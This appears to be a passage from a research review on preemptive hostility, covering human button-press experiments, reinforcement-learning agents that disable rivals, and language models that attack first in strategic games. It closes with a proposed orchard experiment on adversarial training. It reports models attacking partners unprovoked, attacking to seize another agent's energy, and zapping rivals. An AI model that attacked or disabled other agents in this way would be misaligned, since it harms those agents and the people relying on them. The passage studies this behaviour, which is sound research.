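Pressing is the better choice once *q* exceeds 100/550, or about 18%. With half the participants pressing, a player could expect 1,175 yen from pressing and only 1,000 from holding back. The participants' fear was partly self-fulfilling, much as in Schelling's account of surprise attack. If they had all expected restraint, each would have done best by holding back.

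A player who maximised the lowest average return would press regardless of what the others were likely to do, because pressing leaves a player with 950 yen instead of 500 when the other player is certain to attack. In the one-sided game, the same player would not press and would keep the full 1,500 yen.

The same three researchers repeated the two-sided game with smaller stakes in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). Their instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". Almost everyone who attacked in 2013 had done so within the first second, so this time the program kept recording presses for ten seconds even after the other player had pressed. This let the researchers count people who wanted to attack but were too slow.

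| | 2013 experiments | 2017 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen |
| Cost of attacking | 100 yen | 100 yen |
| Loss from being attacked | 1,000 yen | 500 yen |
| Attack rate in the two-sided game | 50% of 32 people, 30% of 132 people | 19.3% of 176 people |
| Attack rate above which pressing pays | 18% | 33% |

The thresholds in the last row come from the calculation above, not from the studies. The researchers suggest that people attacked less often in 2017 because being attacked would have hurt them less. The thresholds fit this explanation, but the two attack rates in 2013 differed, so something besides the stakes, possibly only chance, also affected the rates.

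The 34 people who pressed in 2017 feared an attack more than the payoffs justified. At an attack rate of 19.3%, pressing earned about 861 yen on average, while holding back earned about 904.

The researchers also tested whether people attack outsiders more readily. They grouped participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then paired each with someone from the same group or the other one. In 2013, 29% attacked a member of their own group and 32% attacked an outsider, a difference too small to mean much. In 2017, both rates were 19.3%. These groups had no history, so the result is weak evidence about groups that have fought before.

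After the 2017 game, participants rated how worried they had been that the other player would press first. On a seven-point scale, attackers averaged 5.47 and non-attackers 3.72. This supports the fear explanation, although attackers may have remembered more fear than they felt because it would justify the attack.

To check for spite more directly, the researchers asked about satisfaction. Of the 34 attackers, 17 said they would be happier with mutual restraint than with a successful attack, 12 were indifferent, and 5 preferred the attack. The researchers conclude that very few people attacked out of spite. The 12 indifferent attackers are harder to classify, because someone motivated only by money should have preferred the extra 100 yen from mutual restraint.

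### A threat that lasts many rounds

In the preemptive strike game, the danger lasts a minute. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied a longer version of the problem, which they call the first-strike game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can deactivate the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less in later rounds, and can no longer deactivate the attacker.

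This resembles the repeated pantry game, but players can also lose their past earnings. A player who has cooperated for a long time therefore has more to lose from a sudden attack, so the end of a long peace could be more dangerous than its beginning.

Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of their game to separate spite, fear of other people's spite, and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and they found that mutual trust could greatly reduce hostility. People in the game with the red button also feared spite that hardly anyone seemed to have. The two games differ enough that this agreement is useful evidence.

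### Learning agents that can remove each other

Researchers have to infer the incentives of reinforcement learning agents from rewards and behaviour, because the agents have no feelings of fear or spite to report. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time.

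An agent earns no points for hitting the other, and the agent that is hit loses none directly. The attacker benefits only by having the apples to itself for a while. Each agent learned separately over 40 million training steps, using a neural-network version of Q-learning. The researchers measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play.

Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the other agent for longer. They fired less when apples were plentiful, because one agent could not collect them all. As in the repeated pantry game, agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, since the benefit of removing a competitor comes later.

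Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving agent is harder to learn than picking up apples. Some peaceful agents may not have learned to shoot well, so a low attack rate does not always mean an agent has no incentive to attack. The firing rate also includes misses and retaliation, so it does not measure how often an agent shot first at a peaceful partner.

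### Calculating fear and greed

Leibo and colleagues calculated the incentives to attack from four average returns:

- *R*, when both players cooperate
- *T*, for an aggressor whose partner cooperates
- *S*, for a cooperator whose partner is aggressive
- *P*, when both are aggressive

They call *T* − *R* greed and *P* − *S* fear. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the same comparisons the predatory and preemptive incentives.

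The table applies them to three standard games with payoffs from Leibo and colleagues, then to the 2013 button game and the pantry game. *P* for the button game again assumes that two attackers are equally likely to be first.

| Game | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
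| Button game, in yen | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 950 | −100 | 450 |
| Pantry game, open work or strike | 10 | 3 | −10 | 3 | −7 | 13 |

Like the Stag Hunt, the button game and the pantry game have negative greed and positive fear, so the only material reason to attack is the risk that the partner will. In the one-sided button game, the partner cannot attack, so only greed applies, and it is negative.

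A game such as Gathering has no single "cooperate" or "attack" action, so the researchers had to estimate the four returns. They took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They paired these policies in each version of the game and averaged the scores. This method gives a number for each incentive even when cooperation takes hundreds of steps.

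Most versions of Gathering in which the scores showed a conflict between individual and shared interests were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed and fear were both positive, so an agent had a reason to shoot even a partner that would never shoot back. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time, so even the fear incentive came largely from the chance to collect more apples.

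Gathering shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce attacks without any reward for hurting a partner. It does not show that agents attacked to avoid being attacked, because both always had a beam and shooting a peaceful partner usually increased the shooter's reward. A version in which only one agent had a beam would have shown how often agents fired when they could not be hit, as a one-sided version did in the experiments with people.

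### Ordinary learners that choose safety

An agent trained against worst-case partners hunts hare in a Stag Hunt by design. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary learners usually end up hunting hare too.

In their version, two agents that both hunt stag get 4 each. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. An agent that hunts stag alone gets *c*, which is a large loss such as −10. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, stag is the better choice when:

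$$4p-10(1-p)>3p+(1-p)$$

This requires *p* to be above 11/12, or about 92%. Each agent starts training with a random probability of hunting stag. The chance that both start below 11/12 is (11/12)², or 84%. In that case, each learns that hare gives a higher reward and hunts it more often. So at most 16% of training runs can end with both hunting stag. When the loss for hunting alone is 100, the limit falls to about 2%.

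Tang and colleagues proved the general form of this limit and tested it with PPO, the learning method that IPPO applies to each agent separately. In ten runs at each of four values of *c*, from −5 to −100, PPO rarely learned to hunt stag, and it did so less often as the loss grew.

These agents maximised their average return and never assumed a hostile partner. They learned to avoid stag because an untrained partner behaves almost at random, which makes cooperation risky early in training. By the time both partners had become predictable, they were hunting hare. If an agent trained against worst-case partners also avoids a risky joint task, its developers would need to compare it with an ordinary learner before attributing the avoidance to worst-case training.

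Tang and colleagues' remedy, reward-randomised policy gradient, trains pairs of agents in many copies of the game with randomly altered payoffs. In some copies, the reward for catching a stag is so high, or the penalty for hunting it alone so low, that the agents learn to cooperate. The program then tests every pair in the original game and trains the best one further there. Tang and colleagues prove that if payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability that training in *N* altered games produces at least one pair that hunts stag is at least 1 − 0.6<sup>*N*</sup>, which is over 99% for ten games.

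The same difficulty appeared in games with movement. In Monster-Hunt, two agents earn 5 points each for catching a monster together, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Apples are worth 2 points and carry no risk. Ordinary learners missed the best cooperative strategy even with methods meant to increase exploration, while learners trained with reward randomisation found it consistently.

### When an attack is a gift

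Tang and colleagues also used a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller cells. Two agents can catch fleeing computer-controlled cells more easily by surrounding them, but the larger agent can also eat the smaller one. In the standard setting, agents gain points for mass they eat and lose points for mass they lose.

Ordinary learners at first hunted alone, sometimes near each other. Then one agent would happen to eat the other and get a large reward, which made its policy more aggressive. Eventually both agents kept apart and hunted alone. The agents attacked for gain and withdrew in response to attacks, so this is not evidence of preemptive hostility either.

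In another setting, agents lost no points when eaten. The table compares ordinary policy-gradient learners, trained as a population, with agents trained by reward randomisation. The last two columns give average counts per episode.

| Training | Reward | Cooperative hunts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary population | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Reward randomisation | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The more cooperative agents attacked more than twice as often because they had learned to feed each other, and eating a partner's pieces counted as an attack. One agent split itself into small pieces and let its partner eat some of them, and the partner later did the same in return. Counting only attacks would have made the better partners look more hostile.

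An agent can learn to be careful with aggressive partners without becoming careful with everyone. Tang and colleagues trained an agent with both cooperative and competitive partners, then switched the partner's type halfway through a test episode. When the partner turned competitive, the adaptive agent earned 0.7 in the second half, close to the 0.8 earned by an agent trained only to compete. When the partner turned cooperative, the adaptive agent adjusted partially, earning 2.5, compared with 1.1 for the agent trained only to compete and 3.6 for one trained only to cooperate.

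### Language models in preemption games

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, paired language models with copies of themselves and had them choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game, and neither player knew how many rounds there would be. The instructions gave no numerical payoffs but ranked attacking a peaceful partner best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful.

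At least one player attacked in 52 of 80 games, and 51 of those attacks came in the first round, before the other side had done anything. OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes explained its choice in worst-case terms, calling an attack the "maximin, risk-dominant choice". Attacking does rule out the worst outcome, but the outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a player could equally attack for gain. In another game, GPT-5 justified an attack by saying that attacking "strictly dominates" doing nothing.

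Chupilkin cautions that these explanations are generated text and not a direct view of a model's motives. The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked under these rules, but when both players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, all of its games ended in an attack.

Letting the models send messages reduced the share of games with an attack from 65% to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and reciprocity. But the models could see messages only from the second round, and 33 of the 34 games with an attack ended in the first, so most of the reduction must have come before any model had read a message. Just being told they could communicate may have made the models more willing to wait.

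In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), models had an even clearer reason to attack for gain, because agents running out of energy could attack another agent to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions described the situation as a game. Four other models never attacked in this test. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per setting.

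*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer to testing preemption with a simulated nuclear crisis called "First Strike Fear". In early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to calm the crisis even when told that its survival required a preemptive attack. Because the scenario's instructions recommend striking first, an attack could reflect obedience as easily as fear.

In a Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested language models in this game. They usually hunted stag when they knew nothing about the other player, but less often when told that the other player was not very similar to them. Claude, for example, hunted stag less often at any similarity score below 80%, although it still did so at least half the time when the score was zero. This is better evidence of caution about an unfamiliar partner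 than the attack games provide, but the cautious choice was to hunt hare, and the models could not disable the other hunter.

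## Experiments that would test for preemptive hostility

The experiments described so far had either worst-case training or a way to disable a partner, but not both. The protocol proposed below combines the two. Nobody has run it, so the payoffs and predictions are only calculations.

In this experiment, two agents share an orchard, and each can raise a shield or fire a beam that temporarily disables the other. Researchers train many agents by eight methods, freeze their policies and pair them with partners they did not encounter in training. They record which agents fire at a partner that has done nothing hostile, then change the rules to find out why those agents do it.

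### Problems with the standard harvesting game

The closest existing game is Commons Harvest, where agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat and can zap one another with a beam. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a fast version. An eaten apple regrows with probability 0.025 if at least three other apples are nearby, 0.005 if there are two and 0.001 if there is one. If there are none, it never regrows, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch.

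These rules give an agent good reasons to zap a partner that poses no threat to it. Removing the partner leaves more apples for the agent and keeps a greedy partner from stripping the patch. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) notes that the group can do as well as possible only if agents attack players that harvest unsustainably.

Language models have already used the beam to try to stop a rival from stripping patches. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a variant of Commons Harvest with hidden rules, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote of one such rival, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." A first strike in Commons Harvest could therefore be motivated by greed or policing rather than fear.

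Both studies measured fear and greed in their games, but in a different sense from the one relevant here. Guo, Shi and colleagues compared agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on their own rewards, which differ mainly in how many apples they leave on the trees. In that comparison, "fear" means the risk that others will overharvest, not the risk that they will shoot.

The two studies also differ on greed, the incentive to defect when others cooperate. In *SocialJax*, an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, but in *OpenSocialJax*, where OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna played both roles, defecting earned more no matter how many others cooperated. The incentives evidently depend on the rules and the players, so researchers would have to measure them again in any new game.

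### An orchard where striking a helper never pays

In the proposed game, each agent has trees that only it can pick, worth 20 points over a 400-step episode. Heavy fruit grows between the two plots, takes both agents to lift, and is worth another 20 points to each. *SocialJax* already has a similar rule in its Coop Mining game, where gold ore gives each miner 8 points only if two to four of them mine it within three steps.

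With private trees, an agent gains no fruit by removing its partner, and a partner without a beam can't destroy the agent's food. The plots also need several exits, or an unarmed partner could trap the agent by standing in a gateway.

An agent loses 1 point for each shot it fires. A hit disables the other agent for 100 steps, so four hits keep it out for a whole episode. A raised shield blocks the beam, but the agent behind it works at 60% of normal speed and can't fire. In each episode, one agent can fire from step 20 and the other only from step 40. The agent that can fire earlier is chosen at random, except in the tests, where it is always the trained agent so that it has a chance to strike first.

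If we ignore the opening steps and walking time, an agent with a helpful partner earns 40 points by working openly, 24 by working behind its shield and 16 by keeping the partner disabled. With an attacker, it earns 0, 12 and 16 points for the same choices. Striking a helper therefore earns the agent 24 fewer points than working openly, and its only benefit is protection.

The tests vary three features: whether the partner has a beam, whether the agent's own hits last 100 steps or 5 (the weak beam), and whether the shield slows work to 60% or 90% of normal speed. The agent can see whether its partner is armed, and an armed partner's beam always works at full strength. The table gives the lowest possible return for each choice. For an agent with the weak beam, "strike" means firing once and then working openly.

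| Partner | Agent's hit lasts | Speed with shield | Work openly | Guard | Strike | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 100 steps | 60% | 0 | 12 | 16 | Strike |
| Armed | 100 steps | 90% | 0 | 18 | 16 | Guard |
| Armed | 5 steps | 60% | 0 | 12 | −1 | Guard |
| Armed | 5 steps | 90% | 0 | 18 | −1 | Guard |
| Unarmed | 100 steps | 60% | 20 | 12 | 16 | Work openly |
| Unarmed | 100 steps | 90% | 20 | 18 | 16 | Work openly |
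| Unarmed | 5 steps | 60% | 20 | 12 | 19 | Work openly |
| Unarmed | 5 steps | 90% | 20 | 18 | 19 | Work openly |

At worst, an unarmed partner refuses to help with the heavy fruit, which leaves the agent with its own 20 points. Striking has the highest worst-case return in only one of the eight conditions, the one in the first row, where most of the training takes place. Before training, researchers should run simple scripted policies to check that the real game gives roughly these returns.

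### Training arms

All the arms use the same game and differ in the partner that the agent meets during training.

| Training arm | Partner during training | Best policy in the first-row condition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Another learner trained in the same way | Work openly |
| Varied population | Cooperative partners with different habits and skill | Work openly |
| Small action perturbations | A cooperative partner whose moves sometimes change for the worse | Work openly |
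| Unrestricted adversary | A network that learns only to lower the agent's return | Strike |
| KL-limited adversary, four strengths | The same, with a penalty for departing from the real partner's behaviour | Depends on strength |
| Rational, regret-based adversary | A partner that exposes the agent's avoidable losses but must play well with somebody | Sometimes work openly, sometimes guard |
| Partner types with beliefs | Either a cooperator or a traitor, which the agent must identify | Work openly at first |
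| Matched random harm | A partner that attacks as often as the unrestricted adversary, but at random | Strike if attacks are frequent enough |

Some self-play agents may also learn to strike. Early in training, both agents act almost at random and shoot each other by accident, so disabling the partner could become a habit before cooperation has a chance to earn reward. Tang and colleagues saw ordinary learners settle on the safe choice in the Stag Hunt for a similar reason. The protocol therefore compares strike rates between experimental arms instead of assuming that self-play agents never strike.

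The small-perturbation arm should alter only how the partner moves and picks fruit, because a replaced action could otherwise fire the beam at the agent. Li, Mao and colleagues replaced one action in five for a single agent. At that rate, a partner within range for 20 steps has a 99% chance of at least one replaced action, and if that action is a shot, the agent is out for 100 steps.

Researchers can roughly calculate which strengths to try for the KL-limited adversary. If the real partner decides once per episode whether to attack, and does so in one episode in a hundred, an agent trained with Qu and colleagues' method should work openly up to a τ of about 0.19, guard up to about 1.15 and strike above that. Values of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10 would cover all three behaviors. The algorithm applies its penalty at every step, so researchers would need to adjust these values after a pilot run.

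The adversary in the sixth arm maximises regret because the rationality rule of Lauffer and colleagues would still let it attack first. In the first-row condition, an agent that minimises its largest regret should work openly three times in seven, guard otherwise, and never strike.

The most important control is matched random harm, in which the partner fires at random moments but as often as the unrestricted adversary does when able to fire. Agents trained against an adversary are attacked more than agents trained in self-play, so they might learn to strike first simply because they are shot often. The control must match the rate of attack rather than the damage done, because an agent that always strikes first suffers no damage, and a partner matched to that would be harmless.

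If only the attack rate matters, the two arms should produce similar behavior. A difference would suggest that how the adversary times its attacks also matters, for example by waiting for the shield to come down. Li, Mao and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested teams under random, greedy and learned disturbances with the same budget.

Every arm should use the same network, with memory, and get the same amount of tuning. Li, Mao and colleagues found that hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of their 18 tasks. A small extra group of agents should train only against a scripted attacker. If these agents don't learn to strike first, the beam is probably too hard to aim, and an absence of strikes in the other arms would be weak evidence against preemptive hostility.

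### Justified strikes and strikes that carry over

Suppose an agent trained against the unrestricted adversary meets an armed but peaceful partner and disables it at step 20. This is preemptive hostility, but it is also the correct solution to the problem the agent trained on. The training worked, but its assumption that partners are adversarial was wrong for this one.

It would be more worrying if the agent also disabled a partner that visibly had no beam. With the worst unarmed partner, the agent gets 20 points by working openly and 16 by striking. Strikes would also be more worrying when the agent's beam is too weak to protect it, or when the shield is good enough that guarding is safer. In all these conditions, worst-case reasoning favours something other than striking, so a strike would have carried over from cases where it was favoured. Only such strikes are evidence of a general disposition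 to attack.

An agent might also shoot an unarmed partner because it never learned what a missing beam means. To teach the agent this, the experiment removes both agents' beams in one training episode in five. The agent can then learn that a partner without a beam never disables anyone, but it gets no practice in deciding whether to shoot one. In the test, only the partner's beam is missing. If the agent kept its shield up in the training episodes without beams, it hasn't learned that unarmed partners are harmless, so its shots at them are hard to interpret. If it worked with its shield down in those episodes and still shoots an unarmed partner in the test, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

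Ignorance could still explain the strikes, though. In training, the agent had a beam only when its partner had one too, so it may have learned to fire whenever its own beam is ready, without checking its partner's. Agents in the random-harm arm could pick up the same habit, which is another reason to compare the two arms. A stricter version would let armed agents meet unarmed partners on one training map and then test them on different maps. If they still fired on unarmed partners there, it would be hard to attribute the strikes to ignorance.

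### Test partners and measurements

The test partners come from separate training runs, and each kind of partner should include several policies so that the results don't depend on one policy's quirks.

- **Cooperative:** picks its own fruit, helps with the heavy fruit and has no beam.
- **Clumsy:** the same, but makes a random move 30% of the time. It appears with and without a beam, because a bump may look more like the start of an attack if the partner is armed.
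- **Armed but peaceful:** the cooperative policy with a beam that it never fires.
- **Retaliating:** the same, but fires back once the agent has fired at it.
- **Hostile:** attacks as soon as its beam is ready.

The armed but peaceful partner and the retaliating partner behave identically until the agent fires. Agents should therefore strike first equally often with both, and a clear difference between the two rates would point to a mistake in the experiment. Trials with the retaliating partner also show whether the agent stops attacking once its partner fires back.

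The Melting Pot collection of games already works much this way. Under the rules in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), researchers may train agents on the map but not with the test partners, and the agents can't learn during the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes partners for Commons Harvest that are close to two of those above. Some zap readily, while "pacifist" ones can zap but were trained with a penalty for doing so.

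Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the tested agents, which can't distinguish an agent that attacks its partner from one that harvests poorly. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest measuring the other players' return, as a sign of how trained agents might affect people. In the orchard, the partner earns 20 if the agent does nothing, 32 if it guards, 40 if it works openly and close to 0 if it keeps the partner disabled. A return well below 20 therefore means the agent harmed the partner.

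The central measurement is the number of first strikes per opportunity. An opportunity begins when the partner comes within range while the agent's beam is ready and nobody has yet fired. Counting shots per episode would make an agent that keeps its distance look peaceful. Some test episodes should begin with the partner already in range, so that even an agent that avoids its partner has to choose whether to fire.

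Researchers should also record how long the agent keeps its shield up, how far it stays from its partner, how much heavy fruit the pair lifts, and how often the agent fires at empty squares. An agent that fires at empty squares as often as at its partner is probably firing at random.

Another test could start just after an accidental hit, when the agent has woken up and the partner has gone back to work. Li, Mao and colleagues measure recovery similarly, by starting episodes in a disturbed state and then removing the disturbance. A strike at this point would be retaliation rather than preemption, but the test would show whether one accident can end cooperation permanently.

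### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes a partner that is harmless in practice.

| Test | Fear | Greed | Withdrawal | Unfamiliarity | General hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed but peaceful partner | Strikes first | Works openly | Guards or keeps away | Bumps into the partner, misses heavy fruit | Strikes first |
| Same partner without a beam | Works openly | Works openly | Still guards or keeps away | Same mistakes | Strikes first |
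| Armed partner, agent's beam too weak to protect it | Guards | Works openly | No change | Same mistakes | Strikes first |
| Armed partner, better shield | Guards | Works openly | Guards more | Same mistakes | Strikes first |
| Armed partner from the agent's own training run | Strikes first | Works openly | No change | Mistakes mostly disappear | Strikes first |
| Return of the armed but peaceful partner | Well below 20 | About 40 | 20 to 32 | Usually 20 to 40 | Well below 20 |

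Fear and general hostility predict the same thing in the first row, so a test with only armed partners could not separate them. Their predictions differ in the second, third and fourth rows. The one-sided version of the button game used the same idea to separate fear from spite in people.

If agents strike only out of greed, there should be no strikes anywhere in the table, because an agent gets no extra fruit when its partner is gone. To check this part of the design, researchers could train another group of self-play agents with shared trees. These agents should strike more often, as the agents in Gathering did when apples were scarce.

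A real agent may well fit two columns at once. For example, it could guard against armed partners out of fear and also bump into unfamiliar ones. Measuring shield use separately from collisions helps distinguish guarding from clumsiness.

### How many training runs it would take

The unit of analysis should be the training run, because all of a policy's test episodes reflect the single run that produced it. If a policy strikes first in 900 out of 1,000 episodes, that is strong evidence about the policy but very little evidence about the training method. Before the experiment, researchers could decide to count a run as "striking first" if its policy does so in at least 10% of its opportunities, which allows for a few accidental strikes.

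Suppose 5% of runs in one arm strike first and 25% in another. By the usual normal approximation, the number of runs that each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the two-sided 5% level, is:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.05\times 0.95+0.25\times 0.75\,\big]}{(0.25-0.05)^2}\approx 46.1$$

This rounds up to 47 runs per arm. In a typical experiment, the policy would strike first in about 2 of the 47 runs in one arm and about 12 in the other. With numbers this small, the approximation slightly underestimates the runs needed, and a standard correction raises the requirement to 59 per arm.

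The figure also covers only one comparison. The protocol has 11 training settings, counting each strength of the KL-limited adversary, and comparing the other ten with self-play increases the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% level by ten to correct for this raises the requirement to 79 runs. Naming two main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory would require fewer runs. These two would compare the unrestricted adversary with self-play and with matched random harm.

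Current practice falls well short of these numbers. Agapiou and colleagues trained each method three times on each game. If a quarter of runs produced a striker, a set of three runs would include none 42% of the time. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which follows the rules of a Melting Pot contest, trains ten times in Commons Harvest and evaluates only the best agent. Selecting the best agent is reasonable in a contest, but it hides the differences between runs that this protocol is meant to measure.

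The experiment needs 517 runs, 47 for each of the 11 settings. Guo, Shi and colleagues report that *SocialJax* can train for a billion steps in a simple game within three hours on one graphics processor. Their standard run for a harder game is 300 million steps. At the simple game's speed, 517 runs of that length would take about 470 hours. Their Commons Harvest simulator is about four times slower, so the runs would probably take about 2,000 hours. The adversarial methods could multiply that several times.

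Even 10,000 hours would be far less than the roughly 230,000 that Li, Mao and colleagues used to study robustness. With the older Melting Pot software, which takes about 150 hours for a billion steps of the simple game, the 517 runs would take over 23,000 hours, and longer with slower games or methods. This may partly explain why researchers have usually settled for a few runs.

### Results that would refute the hypothesis

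The weak form of the hypothesis is that worst-case training makes agents more likely to strike armed but harmless partners. The strong form is that this hostility carries over to partners that even an agent expecting the worst has no reason to strike.

There would be strong evidence against the weak form if agents trained against the unrestricted adversary struck armed, peaceful partners no more often than self-play agents did, while the extra group showed that agents can learn to strike. If none of the 47 adversary-trained runs struck first, the true share that do so would probably be below about 6%. The unrestricted adversary is the harshest in the protocol, so there would be little reason to expect agents trained against milder adversaries to strike more often.

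If agents in the random-harm arm struck as often as those trained against the adversary, worst-case training would still have made agents hostile, but only because it exposed them to attacks. Developers would then have as much reason to worry about any other training with frequent attacks. Showing that the two rates are equal takes more runs than showing that they differ, so a result such as 30 agents striking in one arm and 33 in the other would leave the question partly open.

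The strong form fails if strikes disappear when the partner has no beam, when the agent's beam is weak, or when the shield is good. The agents would then be responding correctly to their training problem, and developers could prevent strikes by changing its assumptions, for example with a tighter budget. If agents from every arm shot unarmed partners equally often, that would also count against the strong form, because the cause would probably be something in the game itself.

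The clearest support for the strong form would be adversary-trained agents that work openly when neither side has a beam but, when only they have one, shoot their partners more often than agents from the self-play and random-harm arms do. The KL-limited arm could then show how much pessimism is needed to produce this behavior. A rate of strikes on unarmed partners that increased with τ would be better evidence than a high rate at a single setting.

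### A version for language-model agents

*OpenSocialJax* could run a version of the orchard for language models with fairly small changes. At every step, the program describes the scene in text, and the model replies with an action, a short label for what it is doing, such as "harvest" or "zap", and a reason of up to 500 characters. A zap sends the target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps, but doesn't directly change anyone's points. Researchers would have to add the private trees, heavy fruit and shields, and make the freeze longer.

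Models may shoot at each other even without worst-case training, so each fine-tuned model would need to be compared with the same model before fine-tuning. In one example from Guo, Fang and colleagues, five copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol played together. One copy had completed a goal of zapping a neighbour by step 10 of the first trial, and others had hit that copy three times by step 40. The example doesn't show who fired first, and the study's analysis covers harvests and rewards, not attacks.

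The full orchard is probably too slow and too difficult for the models that researchers could afford to fine-tune many times. One episode needs up to 800 model replies. The largest model that Qu and colleagues trained, with 4 billion parameters, did poorly in *OpenSocialJax*. In the river-cleaning game, it needed about 21 pick-ups to make each working tool, when two are normally enough.

A text game of ten rounds would be more practical. In each round, the model would choose whether to work openly, guard, or disable its partner. The payoffs would be a scaled-down version of the orchard's. Four training arms would cover the main comparisons: self-play, an unrestricted adversary, a KL-limited adversary, and matched random harm.

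A language model trained on the orchard could also be tested for carried-over hostility in a different setting. For example, it might share a code repository with another agent whose account it can suspend. The other agent would correspond to the unarmed partner if it had read-only access, so that it could suggest changes but not make them. If adversary-trained models suspended such agents more often than models from the other experimental arms did, their hostility would have carried over to a new task as well as a new partner.

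Researchers should word the instructions as carefully as they set the payoffs. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o attacked far less often when the instructions described the situation as a game, so new experiments should test several descriptions, including some that don't sound like games. Unlike the instructions in the simulated nuclear crisis, these should present disabling a partner as one option among others and not recommend it.

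Models can also become cautious during the test itself. In *OpenSocialJax*, agents keep notes from one trial to the next. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 at first left apples to regrow, then mostly concluded from their notes that others would take whatever they saved. Clearing the notes before each new partner would stop an agent from judging that partner by an earlier partner's behaviour.

Models' written explanations could help separate fear from other motives. If a model mentions the partner's beam before firing, that gives some support to fear as the motive, but if the partner has no beam, the model has misread the scene. Given Chupilkin's caution about such explanations, the comparison between armed and unarmed partners should count as stronger evidence. Each fine-tuning run again counts as one independent result, however many conversations the model has.
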